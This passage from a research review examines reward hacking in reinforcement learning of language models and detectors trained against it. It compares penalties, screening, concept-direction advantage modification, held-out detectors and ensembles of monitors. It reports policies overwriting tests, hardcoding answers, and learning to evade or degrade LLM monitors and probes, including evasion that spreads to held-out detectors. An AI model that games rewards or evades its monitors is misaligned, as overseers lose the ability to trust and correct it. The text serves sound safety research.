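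With the perfect detector, penalties kept hacking at about 0%, while screening let it rise to 0.9%. According to the researchers, hacking rose because screening still trained the model on answers that overwrote the tests without meeting the definition of hacking. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a separate testbed for reward hacking, supports the result for penalties. Flat penalties there cut hacking to below 20% while performance on the real task kept improving, and larger penalties worked better. Those penalties also relied on access to the true reward or the true hacking labels.

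Among the imperfect detectors, higher accuracy did not always mean less hacking. When flagged answers were penalised, policies trained against the probe hacked in 0% of their test answers, although the probe classified only 80% of answers correctly during training. Policies trained against the simulated detector with 90% accuracy hacked in 15% on average, because one of the three runs learned to hack. With screening, one of the three probe runs hacked, as did two of the three runs with the LLM monitor. That monitor was right only about half the time, but it flagged 85 to 95% of the hacks and still gave some protection when used as a penalty. Across all detectors, the hacking rate exceeded 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run.

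The size of the penalty helps explain the failure at 90% accuracy. With a penalty of P points, a cheat earns 3.5 − TPR·P on average and an honest failure earns 0.5 − FPR·P. Cheating is therefore worth less than failing only if

P > 3 / (TPR − FPR).

The simulated detector with 90% accuracy has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, so the penalty would have to exceed 3.75 points, but it was only 3. At 70% accuracy, it would have to exceed 7.5. Even with a perfect detector, a penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution only makes cheating worth as much as failing.

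The researchers suggest that the probe did better because it also responded to precursors of hacking, such as overwriting the tests. A correct program that overwrites the tests doesn't count as a hack, so flagging it lowers the probe's measured accuracy. If they are right, flagging such programs also discourages the habit that leads to hacking. The researchers did not test this explanation.

### What false positives cost

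With a perfect detector, both penalties and screening produced models that coded better than models trained without the loophole, so neither method necessarily harms learning. Less accurate detectors did harm it, and the correlation between detector accuracy and final coding performance was 0.75 for penalties and 0.83 for screening.

At equal accuracy, screening left performance 2.3 percentage points higher than penalising did (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). This is consistent with the example above, in which a penalty trains the policy away from a correct solution, while screening only discards it. GRPO also applies one advantage to the whole answer, so a penalty caused by one part of a program may also make the policy less likely to write the harmless parts.

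Screening has its own drawback, because every dropped answer makes the batch smaller. In the probe run that failed, the share of dropped answers grew to more than half. The few hacks the probe missed then made up a larger part of the remaining data and had more influence on the update.

### How much three runs can show

The comparison favours penalties only weakly. Each method had 15 runs, three for each of five detectors, and there were four breakouts with screening and one with penalties. If the two methods were equally good and five of the 30 runs were bound to fail, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in three.

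The results for single detectors are even weaker evidence. If half of all runs with a given detector ended in hacking, there would still be a one in eight chance that three runs all showed none. The probe's perfect record with penalties is therefore compatible with a high failure rate.

The benchmark also provides weak evidence of evasion. In runs that ended in hacking, detector accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training, while in the other runs it fell slightly or rose. The researchers considered the number of runs too small to attribute the fall to evasion. Accuracy also depends on the share of answers that are hacks. A detector with an FPR of 5% and a TPR of 70% is right 95% of the time when no answer is a hack, but 80% when 60% of them are, so its accuracy can fall by 15 points without any change in either rate.

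### The 2026 follow-up

In 2026, Wong and colleagues extended the benchmark to ten seeds per setting and the coding task to 400 steps. They also added two environments. In one, the model answers medical questions and can earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. In the other, it writes short biographies and can earn points for detail by inventing facts.

The larger experiment weakened the case for screening. Even with a perfect detector, the policy started hacking in four of the ten screening runs on the coding task. As the earlier benchmark had suggested, screening removed every full hack, but the update still reinforced correct programs that also overwrote the tests, and nothing taught the policy that overwriting them was wrong. If four runs in ten fail, three runs will all succeed about 22% of the time, so the earlier 0.9% may be partly due to luck as well as shorter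 training.

Ordinary penalties also did badly, with most runs ending in hacking whether the detector was a probe or an LLM monitor. The researchers had trained the probe, a different one from 2025, on general examples of deception. On the coding task it had an FPR of about 10% and a TPR of 51%, well below the roughly 75% needed for a 3-point penalty to make cheating worth less than an honest attempt. With the LLM monitor, which had a TPR of 67% and an FPR of 3.5%, cheating was worth 1.48 points and an honest attempt 1.45. Cheating was therefore the better choice, or nearly so, before the policy had learned anything about the detector.

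A probe trained on hacks from the same coding task, as the 2025 probe was, did suppress hacking. This suggests that the earlier success depended on knowing the loophole. However, the test used an easier set of problems, which reduces hacking by itself. A developer who already has examples of a particular hack might find it simpler to close the loophole.

Even with this probe, training caused some representation drift. Wong and colleagues measured drift as the probe's score, from 0 to 1, on the trained model's activations minus its score on the original model's activations for the same text. Drift was zero when a run used the same seed as one of the runs that had supplied the probe's training examples. On new seeds it averaged −0.32, although hacking remained suppressed. They contrast the drift they observed under penalties with earlier work by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), in which ordinary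 penalties did not appear to be enough to cause it.

#### How hard to push

The follow-up also varied the strength of the detector's signal in the reward. The researchers tested penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 times the correctness reward, different thresholds, and a progressive penalty that grows with the detector's score. To put these on one scale, they divided the average penalty by the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps.

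Runs with a stronger signal hacked less often (r = −0.65), but probes in those runs drifted somewhat more (r = −0.24 between signal strength and the change in score). Weak penalties failed even without evasion, because the policy learned to hack and was only occasionally penalised. With a double-weight progressive penalty on a probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed, and the policy stopped solving problems at all. By then the penalty was about as large as the reward for a correct answer, so an unflagged wrong answer could outrank flagged answers and score highest in its group.

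Raising the penalty P above 3 / (TPR − FPR) is therefore not a complete remedy, because the penalty for false positives rises at the same rate. In one run with a low threshold, the probe flagged about 60% of answers at the start, and the policy never hacked, so every flag was a false positive. Training gradually reduced the flags to almost none, but it also lowered the probe's TPR on a separate set of known hacks from 89% to 48%. This left the probe much less able to recognise any hacking that appeared later, even though the run looked like a success.

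Screening prevented this drift entirely when the detector was a probe. This may be partly because screening rewards differences in score less strongly, but that can't be the full explanation. In the example with 16 answers, the missed cheat's advantage exceeds that of a flagged cheat by 2.31 with the penalty and by 1.50 with screening. Policies trained with screening still learned to hack in ways the probe had missed from the start, and screening brought no benefit with LLM monitors. Wong and colleagues recommend combining screening with a probe whose threshold is low enough to catch attempted hacks as well.

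#### Easier problems

Giving the policy more problems it can solve helps with any detector, because honest solutions then compete with the missed cheats. Without a detector, all runs hacked on the standard problems, which the model initially solved 20% of the time. On an easier set, which it initially solved 49% of the time, 60% of runs hacked, and hacking started about 70 steps later. Training twice as long on the easier set barely changed the final hacking rates, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking.

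Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tested the explanation more directly on two other small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B. They kept the problems the same but limited how many correct answers could contribute to the update at each step. The models started hacking sooner under lower limits.

#### Results outside coding

For the medical and biography tasks, Wong and colleagues lowered the threshold and used easier problems. They also used screening for the probes or a more capable model for the LLM monitors. In the medical task, these changes cut hacking by 22 to 23 percentage points compared with training without a detector, down to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe achieved this despite an AUROC of only 0.65. At its low threshold, it caught 75% of the hacks in a validation set and flagged 48% of the other answers. Performance fell by only 1.2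 points, so discarding many honest answers seems to have done little harm in this task.

On the biography task, the improved LLM monitor reduced hacking by 86 points, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9. The probe's true positive rate was 68% on the data used to set it up and about 30% on the hacks that emerged in training. Removing either screening or the easier problems from the probe's design slightly improved the result, so the recommendations don't apply to every task.

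An earlier abstract by Wong and colleagues for the ICML conference reported that hacking fell from 70–100% to 0% in these environments. The later paper claims only that some interventions returned hacking to its level before training, and that none fully prevented it without affecting performance.

### Putting concept scores into the advantage

Advantage modification, which Wu and Tang proposed in April 2026, is a variant of the penalty that needs no labelled examples of hacking. It uses a direction in activation space that represents the general idea of taking shortcuts. To find this direction, Wu and Tang wrote pairs of sentences on subjects other than coding, in which one sentence described gaming a measure and the other described doing the job properly. The direction d is the difference between the two sentences' activations, averaged over 60 pairs.

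During training, each answer gets a score s = h·d, where h is its activation vector. (The paper places h at the last token of the prompt, but that vector would be the same for every answer in a group, so it presumably means the end of the answer.) The score is then standardised within the group:

z = (s − mean score) / max(standard deviation of the scores, 0.1).

Only answers with above-average scores lose reward. Wu and Tang tried two formulas for those with z > 0:

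additive: r′ = r − αz

multiplicative: r′ = r·[1 − α·σ(z)]

Here α sets the strength of the penalty and σ is the logistic function, which lies between 0.5 and 1 for positive z. GRPO computes the advantages from the modified rewards, so the penalty affects the normalisation.

The table gives the results for α = 2. Hacking is the share of test answers in which the model hacked when it could overwrite the tests. The coding score is the share of LeetCode problems it solved when it could not overwrite them.

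| Method | Phi-4-mini: hacking | Coding score | Llama-3.2-3B: hacking | Coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Suppressing the direction while the model writes | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| LLM monitor with penalty | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Additive | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Multiplicative | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

On Qwen3-4B, the multiplicative version cut hacking from 79.0% to 18.1% and raised the coding score from 11.5% to 20.1%. Results for Qwen3-8B were similar.

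The formulas show why the two versions differ so much. For example, a hack worth 3.5 points with z = 1 (σ(z) = 0.73) keeps 1.5 points under the additive version, still more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. The multiplicative version reduces it to −1.6. With α = 2, the factor 1 − 2σ(z) is negative for every positive z, so any above-average score turns a positive reward into a loss. With α = 1, the same hack would keep 0.94 points and still be worthwhile. This fits the researchers' finding that raising α from 1 to 2 cut the hacking rate of Phi-4-mini from 84.0% to 24.9%.

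Standardising within the group weakens the penalty when hacks are common. Suppose all hacks in a group share one score and all honest answers share a lower one. As hacks become more common, they raise the group's mean and their z falls. Once they make up more than about 31% of the group, z drops below 1.5, and the additive version no longer lowers their reward below that of an honest failure. If every answer hacks with the same score, neither version penalises any of them. In a group without hacks, some honest answers still score above average and lose reward. When Phi-4-mini trained without access to the tests, this made little difference with the multiplicative version, which scored 15.0% compared with 15.2% for ordinary training, but the additive version scored 12.7%.

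The shortcut score separated hacks from other answers with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for unrelated directions such as formality. The shortcut direction also appeared stable, because when Wu and Tang extracted it again from trained models, its cosine similarity with the original was at least 0.99. But those models had trained without advantage modification, so nothing had rewarded them for lowering the score.

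## Held-out detectors

With either penalties or screening, a developer who sees the detector's scores fall cannot tell whether the policy has become honest or evasive. One way to find out is to use only some of the detectors in training and hold out the rest. An honest policy should get low scores from all the detectors, while an evasive policy should still get high scores from the held-out ones.

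*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), an essay by a researcher at Aether Research, argues that any measure of good behaviour is much more useful for evaluation if the model has not been trained on it. Researchers disagree about whether to train on detectors, but a developer who does so must choose which to train on and which to hold out.

### Why testing differs from training

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) uses a hypothetical example to argue for reserving a detector for validation. A developer has a long list of training methods, and only one in ten produces an aligned model. A test passes 90% of the aligned models and 10% of the misaligned ones. The test is also easy to circumvent, because a small change to the weights of any misaligned model that fails would make that model pass.

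Suppose the developer adds a penalty for failing the test. Training will probably find that small change, so the finished model will pass whether or not it is aligned, and the chance that it is aligned stays at about 10%. Now suppose the developer leaves the test out of training, applies it to the finished model, and starts again with another method if the model fails. By Bayes' rule, the first model to pass is aligned with probability

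P(aligned | pass) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%.

The test is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second the developer picks at random from the models that pass it. This requires more training, because only 18% of models pass, so the developer has to train between five and six on average to get one that does. A second test of the same quality, with independent errors, would raise the probability from 50% to 90%.

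The benefit shrinks if aligned models are rarer or the test is worse. If one model in a hundred is aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. A commenter on MacDermott's essay adds that the methods on the list may succeed or fail together. If none of them works, a developer who keeps trying will eventually get a pass. With a 10% pass rate for misaligned models, the chance of at least one pass in seven attempts is better than even.

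*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues against treating training measures and test measures as separate kinds of thing, because most training objectives already correlate with alignment to some degree. The developer is therefore choosing how to divide many imperfect measures between training and testing. The reply agrees with MacDermott that the measures left out of training determine how well the developer can measure alignment afterwards.

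### What the proposal assumes

In MacDermott's example, misaligned models pass the test 10% of the time regardless of how the developer trained them. A developer who trains against detector X and tests with detector Y must similarly assume that training against X leaves Y able to tell deceptive answers from honest ones. If training against X raised the share of misaligned models that pass Y from 10% to 50%, the chance that a passing model is aligned would fall from 50% to 17%. Researchers call it feedback spillover when training against one signal changes another that was never trained against.

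This assumption differs from the claim that X and Y have different blind spots. Suppose each catches 90% of a model's lies before training and their errors are independent. Y then catches 90% of the lies that X misses. If training only made those missed lies more common, Y would still catch 90% of them, and different blind spots would be enough.

But training can also change how the policy writes, and nobody has measured Y on the new answers. A new writing habit could cause both detectors to make errors, even if they made different errors before training. Comparing their errors before training takes little work and will rule out some bad pairs, but testing the assumption requires training against X and then measuring Y.

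### The Aether experiment

Aether Research published a test of this kind in July 2026, in a post by Joey Yudelson. The policy was Qwen3-8B, and the task was a set of short programming problems. The reward depended only on whether a program passed a test the policy could see, so the policy could hardcode the expected answer instead of solving the problem. Honest policies solved at most about 60% of the problems, so hardcoding earned more reward unless a detector penalised it. A length penalty also slightly favoured hardcoding, because hardcoded programs are shorter.

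Apart from the length penalty, the reward was

R = R_task − λP,

where R_task is 1 if the program passes and 0 otherwise, P is the detector's suspicion score on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Many runs used λ = 1. The researchers wanted to see hacking, so they also tried λ = 0.5 and a schedule that raised λ steadily from 0 to 1 during the run.

These settings change how well a hack has to be disguised. If honest answers score close to 0, an honest policy earns at most about 0.6 per problem. A hack with suspicion score s earns 1 − λs. With λ = 1, a policy that hacks every problem does better than an honest one only if its hacks score below 0.4. With λ = 0.5, they only have to score below 0.8, and under the rising schedule hacking is not penalized at first. On a problem that the policy can't solve honestly, any hack scoring below 1 earns more than a failure, even with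 λ = 1.

The six detectors were four LLM monitors and two probes. Claude Haiku 3 was the weak monitor, with an AUROC of 0.90 on example hacks, and DeepSeek-chat was the strong one, with an AUROC of 0.99. Each had two versions, one that read only the output and one that also read the chain of thought. One probe was trained on human-written solutions and hacks for these same problems, and the other was a more general probe trained on different data.

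To score an answer with a probe, the researchers gave the policy's text to a frozen copy of the original model, asked a follow-up question about reward hacking, and applied the probe to the resulting activations. Because the copy was frozen, representation drift could not affect the scores, so a probe could get worse only if the policy's text changed.

Each monitored run trained against one detector and used the other five as held-out detectors. Control runs had no penalty. For the main comparisons, the researchers kept only runs in which the policy at some point hacked in more than 10% of its answers, since there is nothing to measure in a policy that never hacks.

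#### Evasion

The researchers measured evasion by how far the average suspicion score on hacks fell during training. The strong monitor was very hard to evade. The weak monitor was easier, and a policy that learned to evade the version that saw the chain of thought could usually evade the version that didn't, and vice versa. Removing the chain of thought from a monitor's input, or adding it, therefore doesn't produce an independent check.

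Evasion also spread between types of detector, but less. Training against LLM monitors made hacks look slightly less suspicious to the probes. Training against probes sometimes did the same for LLM monitors, though this seemed less common and the error bars were large.

The strong monitor's good record comes mostly from runs in which the policy had little reason to evade it. Policies trained against this monitor started hacking only when the penalty was very low, and the comparison excluded runs without hacking. The lack of hacking at higher penalties is still a good sign, but the included runs cannot show how well the detectors would work if a policy hacked under strong pressure.

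#### Degradation

The researchers measured degradation as a fall in d′. For most detectors, d′ fell a little even in the control runs, probably because the policy's answers changed as it hacked more. The researchers subtracted this fall to isolate the effect of training against a detector.

| Detector used in training | Effect on held-out detectors |
|---|---|
| Strong LLM monitor | Most became better at telling hacks from honest answers |
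| Weak LLM monitor | Probes became worse |
| Probe | All LLM monitors became considerably worse |

Training against a probe seemed to damage the LLM monitors even more than it damaged the other probe, though the error bars are too wide to be sure of that ranking. This is the most surprising result for probes, because they work so differently from LLM monitors that one might expect the two to make a good pair. The use of a frozen model may partly explain the effect. Each probe's score depended entirely on the text, so the policy could lower the score only by changing what it wrote, which the LLM monitors also read.

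Aether does not explain why training against the strong monitor helped the others. Perhaps false alarms from a good monitor train the policy to avoid patterns that make honest code look suspicious. The low penalties in those runs could also have contributed. Oddly, the detector used in training sometimes degraded less than the held-out ones, which the researchers could not explain either.

#### Coupling

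Average changes don't reveal what would happen if a policy did manage to fool the strong monitor, because it so rarely did. The researchers therefore looked at how changes in the detectors varied together from run to run. They fitted a line

ΔY = a + βΔX,

where ΔX is the change in the detector used in training and ΔY is the change in a held-out detector. The slope β estimates how much Y loses for each unit that X loses. They fitted it once for the suspicion scores on hacks and once for d′. This analysis included runs with little hacking.

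For suspicion scores, the slope from the strong monitor to the weak one was about 1 or more, so when the strong monitor's scores for hacks fell slightly, the weak monitor's fell by about as much or more. Slopes from the weak monitor were smaller. In Aether's illustration, when the weak monitor's average score falls from 0.90 to 0.80, the general probe's falls from 0.80 to 0.789, a slope of 0.11. For training against probes, the 90% confidence interval for the effect on the weak monitors included zero.

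A high slope is compatible with the finding that training against the strong monitor usually helped the others. In most runs the strong monitor's score barely fell, so there was little loss to carry over to the others. The slope describes the few runs in which its score did fall, and even then it often fell only from 1.0 to 0.9. We would have to extrapolate far beyond the data to conclude that a policy that completely fooled the strong monitor would also fool the other five.

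### When honest answers begin to look suspicious

In one run, detectors failed in different ways on the same policy. The researchers trained the policy against the weak monitor that read both the output and the chain of thought. The policy began writing in a way that fooled this monitor, and it seems to have written the same way when its code was correct.

| Detector | Hacks | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|
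| Weak LLM monitors | Scores fell to about zero | Scores stayed low |
| Strong LLM monitors | Scores stayed high | Scores rose |
| Probes | Scores were high | Scores rose to meet those of hacks |

Both the weak and the strong monitors were degraded, but only the weak ones were evaded. The d′ of the strong monitor that read the chain of thought fell from 3.75 to 1.25. The probes lost all ability to discriminate, and Aether suggests this may be because the policy's text was always about reward hacking, even when the code was honest.

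A developer who saw only the training monitor's scores would have thought the run a success. The strong monitor and the probes could not have identified which answers were hacks, but they flagged far more answers than before, which would have given the developer reason to distrust the run. This suggests that d′ is too strict a measure for some purposes. A detector that flags everything is useless for sorting answers but may still be good enough for rejecting a policy, although it would also reject an honest policy whose answers were odd in the same way. Aether is considering measuring how often a held-out detector would fail to catch a policy that hacks, which is closer to the practical decision.

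### When a new threshold helps

Moving the threshold can repair a detector whose scores have all shifted by the same amount. It can also repair one whose scores training has stretched or compressed, because the order of the answers is still the same. Suppose training changes every score x to ax + c, with a > 0. The difference between the two means and the standard deviation are both multiplied by a, and c cancels out, so

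d′ = a(mean on hacks − mean on honest answers) / (a × standard deviation)

is the same as before. A threshold at at + c, where t is the old threshold, flags exactly the answers that the old one would have flagged before the shift.

Degradation cannot be fixed this way. Assuming normal distributions with equal spread, catching 90% of hacks with the strong monitor in the run described above would have meant flagging 0.7% of honest answers originally and 51% after d′ fell to 1.25.

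Across Aether's runs, the suspicion scores of different detectors tended to fall together more than their d′ values did. If that holds elsewhere, training against one detector is more likely to teach a model to evade a held-out detector than to degrade that detector, and recalibrating the held-out detector after training would often make it useful again. Yudelson is unsure how seriously to take this result.

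The developer needs answers from the trained policy that are known to be honest to set a new threshold for a given FPR. With only 100 of these, a threshold for a 1% FPR depends on the one or two highest scores, so several hundred would be better. The developer also needs known hacks to measure how many the new threshold catches. In coding tasks, hidden tests can identify both. No comparable test exists for lies about what only the model knows, and a developer who could reliably label such answers would have less need for a detector.

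If the unlabelled scores form two separate clusters, the policy is probably producing two kinds of answer, and the developer can identify them by reading a sample from each cluster. But a policy that hacks almost all the time produces only one cluster. If its hacks have also become less suspicious, that cluster may lie where the developer would expect an honest policy's scores.

### Later evidence

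Aether trained one model in one environment a few dozen times, and warns against putting much confidence in any single correlation. Later in 2026, Wong and colleagues ran a similar comparison on their own coding task. In three runs with Qwen3 235B as the training monitor, its accuracy fell by 43%. The researchers then applied three LLM monitors they had not used in these runs.

| Monitor | Role | Fall in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
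|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | Used in training | 43% | not reported |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Held out | 34% | 19–50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Held out | 33% | 14–51% |
| GLM 5.1 | Held out | 30% | 12–48% |

The held-out monitors lost at least two thirds as much accuracy as the one used in training. Each came from a different company, so using a monitor from another developer was not enough to prevent the loss. But all of them used the same prompt, and Wong and colleagues suggest that stronger monitors or better prompts might have improved the results.

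Part of the loss may not be spillover, since accuracy can fall simply because hacks become more common, as they did in these runs. Aether's d′ avoids this problem, and its control runs help separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of more hacking.

*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* (2026) reports contrary evidence. It trained open models with rewards for completing a task and for satisfying a monitor that read their reasoning, and the models learned to fool the monitor. One environment used programming problems with an honest solution, and in the other, Largest Island, the models could earn reward only by hacking. Linear probes on the activations from the reasoning still had high recall (TPR) after the monitor had failed.

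That is encouraging for the plan of training against LLM monitors and testing with probes. These probes differ from Aether's in a way that may matter: they looked for information in the model's internal representations that a monitor could not find in its text, whereas Aether's probes read a frozen model that had only the text. But high recall alone doesn't show that a detector still works. At the end of Aether's worst run, the probes gave high scores to both hacks and honest answers, so they too could have had high recall without being able to tell them apart.

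Yudelson expects that a company that trains on LLM monitors and evaluates with probes, or does the reverse, will often be fine but will sometimes be misled. Before the experiment, the researchers could not have predicted even whether training against one type of detector would help or harm the other. They recommend relying on a held-out detector only if there is some empirical or theoretical reason to think it will still work after the training.

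### Which detector to hold out

The strongest detector is the most attractive choice for both training and the final check. Aether's results favour using it in training, because policies rarely fooled it and the held-out detectors usually improved. The final check would then depend on weaker detectors. If the coupling estimates are right, a policy that learned to fool the strong detector would probably fool a weaker one too, so a low score from the weaker detector would be least informative for the policies the developer most needs to catch.

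Holding out the strongest detector means training against a weaker one that the policy can more easily fool. The strong detector may then catch the hacks, since in Aether's experiment the policy that learned to evade the weak monitor only partly evaded the others. But the strong detector may also degrade, as it did in the run where honest answers began to look suspicious. A developer with two strong detectors could train against one and hold out the other, provided a trial run had shown that this training did not harm the held-out detector.

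### When to check

In Aether's runs, the detectors that degraded usually did so gradually. If a developer checks a held-out detector only at the end of training, it may have stopped working long before. Checking it several times during training gives the developer a chance to stop the run while the detector is still reliable.

If the developer checks the held-out detector often, adjusts the training every time the scores look bad, and keeps the adjustments that improve them, the detector becomes part of the optimization. This pressure is much weaker than in training, because ten pass-or-fail checks can convey at most ten bits of information about the detector, while each of the coding runs by Wong and colleagues produced 102,400 answers for a monitor to score. MacDermott likewise notes that developers can overfit to validation data, but that in practice this is much less of a problem than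 overfitting in training.

How the developer responds to a bad result also matters. Abandoning the run and trying an unrelated method is close to the random selection in MacDermott's example. But if the developer tunes the penalty until the held-out score improves, or releases the version of the model with the lowest score, they are searching for models that pass the test, and some will pass because of the test's errors.

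The standard way to limit this in machine learning is to use one dataset for repeated checks and another only once. A developer could do the same with detectors, using one during the run and withholding another until the end. The withheld detector might still become less accurate during training without anyone noticing, but the developer can save answers from every stage and score them all with it afterwards. This would reveal a gradual decline, and the scores could not have influenced the run. The developer would still learn of the problem too late to save that run, and would need labels for a sample of answers from each stage.

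After accidentally letting graders see its models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning, OpenAI compared the models' monitorability across stages of training. The monitorability score, which measures how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning, stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. OpenAI also reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not rerun the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research considers this moderately strong evidence that the mistake did no important damage to monitorability, because a very large effect would have shown up in the score.

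## Ensembles and rotation

A developer with several detectors can train against all of them as an ensemble, so that a lie earns full reward only if every detector misses it, but then none of those detectors can serve as a held-out check. Rotation is a variant that takes less compute. It uses one detector to score the answers at each training step and switches detectors between steps.

### Ways to combine detectors

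Suppose three detectors each miss 10% of lies and flag 1% of honest answers, and their errors are independent. An any-flag rule flags an answer if at least one detector does. A lie escapes only if all three miss it, which happens 0.1³ = 0.1% of the time, but the false positive rate rises from 1% to 1 − 0.99³ = 2.97%. Other voting rules give different trade-offs between missed lies and false positives.

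| Rule | Lies missed | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 10% | 1% |
| Any of the three flags | 0.1% | 2.97% |
| At least two flag | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| All three flag | 27.1% | 0.0001% |

If the detectors' scores are on a common scale, the any-flag rule amounts to comparing the maximum score with a single threshold. In work on reward models, where a low score is bad, the same idea appears as worst-case optimization, which uses the lowest reward in the ensemble.

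A developer can also average the scores. Suppose each of k detectors has the same d′ and the same standard deviation σ, and the correlation between the errors of any two is ρ. Averaging preserves the gap between the mean scores of lies and honest answers, but the variance falls to σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k. The average therefore has

d′(average) = d′·√n_eff, where n_eff = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

Here n_eff is the effective number of independent detectors. With normally distributed scores, a detector that misses 10% of lies at a 1% FPR has a d′ of 3.61. Averaging three independent detectors raises d′ to 6.25 and cuts missed lies to 0.004% at the same FPR. The any-flag rule misses about 0.6% once the developer tightens the thresholds for a 1% FPR. If ρ is 0.4, however, n_eff for three detectors is only 1.67, and their average misses 1% of lies.

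Averaging detector scores works well on a model that has never trained against the detectors. It is weaker under optimization because a low score from one detector can offset a high score from another. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 average 0.37, which is below a detection threshold of 0.5, even though the maximum score is above it.

Averaging the raw scores of linear probes on the same layer produces another linear probe, whose weights are the average of the originals. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a more varied ensemble, with a separate linear probe on each of six layers. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* also recommends several probes over a single direction, although the recommendation rests on detection tests, with no training against the probes.

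### Shared blind spots

Now suppose that 5% of lies fool all three detectors, and that errors on the other lies are independent. Each detector still misses 10% of lies overall, so it misses 5.3% of the others. The joint miss rate is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5.01%.

That is about fifty times the rate for fully independent detectors, and adding more detectors with the same blind spot can't bring it below 5%.

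Optimization then favours those lies. In the earlier example with a KL penalty and β = 0.1, if a single detector misses 10% of lies, the best policy favours undetected lies over the truth by about 550 to 1. Three fully independent detectors reduce those odds to about 5.5 to 1, but three detectors with the shared blind spot reduce them only to about 275 to 1.

Even with the independent detectors, the optimal policy mostly lies if the detectors' errors are consistent enough to learn. The main benefit of independence is that the policy has more trouble finding lies that fool all the detectors. The reference model in that example lies in 20% of its answers. At 256 answers per training step, the batch size that Wong and colleagues used, it would produce a lie that fools three independent detectors about once in 20 steps. With the shared blind spot, it would produce two or three such lies per step.

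### Reward-model ensembles

Researchers had already tried ensembles against overoptimization of reward models, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement and trained ensembles of five smaller models to imitate it. The five had the same training data but different random seeds. The researchers compared the average reward, the lowest reward and an uncertainty-weighted reward,

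R = average of the five rewards − λ × variance of the five rewards,

which penalises answers on which the models disagree.

They first used the ensembles to pick the best of n sampled answers, without training the policy. Scoring answers by the ensemble's lowest reward or its uncertainty-weighted reward prevented overoptimization, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Scoring by the average did not prevent it with the noisy labels. In reinforcement learning, the first two rules reduced overoptimization, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

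Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained a language model five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each result five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. The reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data, but they disagreed more as the policy moved away from it, especially if they came from different pretraining runs.

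Diversity in pretraining helped on a summarization task. Each ensemble or single reward model chose the best of many candidate summaries, and its choice was compared with an ordinary sample from the same summarization model. The summaries chosen by ensembles with different pretraining won 90% of these comparisons, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for single reward models.

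Yet five kinds of reward hacking survived even in the more diverse ensembles. For example, the share of a chat assistant's answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although only about 8% of the preferred answers in the training data were lists. Summaries doubled in length. Every reward model in the ensemble gave higher scores to these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalise. The researchers suggest that ensembles give good warnings near the boundary between good and bad answers, but that their members extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data. Deception detectors are also classifiers fitted to a limited set of answers, so they could fail in the same way.

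### Averaging evaluators in newer experiments

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics without showing it the correct answers. Four language models, including the one being trained, estimated the probability that each solution was correct. The reward was the average logarithm of these probabilities.

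Averaging the logarithms of the evaluators' probabilities is more conservative than averaging the probabilities themselves. Three probabilities of 0.99 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.75, but averaging their logarithms is equivalent to a probability of 0.31. Accuracy still eventually collapsed while the reward kept rising, as it had with a single evaluator. Showing a single evaluator the correct answers to 1% of the problems stabilised training far better than adding three more evaluators did.

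### How independent language-model judges are

The value of combining LLM monitors from different companies in an ensemble may depend on how much independent information they provide, which Kohli (2026) measured in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The majority view of 100 human annotators served as the correct answer.

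The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so by the formula above

n_eff = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

As the number of judges k grows, the effective number of independent judges n_eff approaches 1/0.391, or about 2.6, so no number of similar judges would match three independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on the same 5.1% of the items, compared with less than 0.1% if their errors had been independent. The group was no more accurate than its best member. More sophisticated vote weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the group's accuracy and that of independent judges.

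Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which the annotators disagreed. But judges were also far from independent in studies of other tasks. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data for online shops, 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51.

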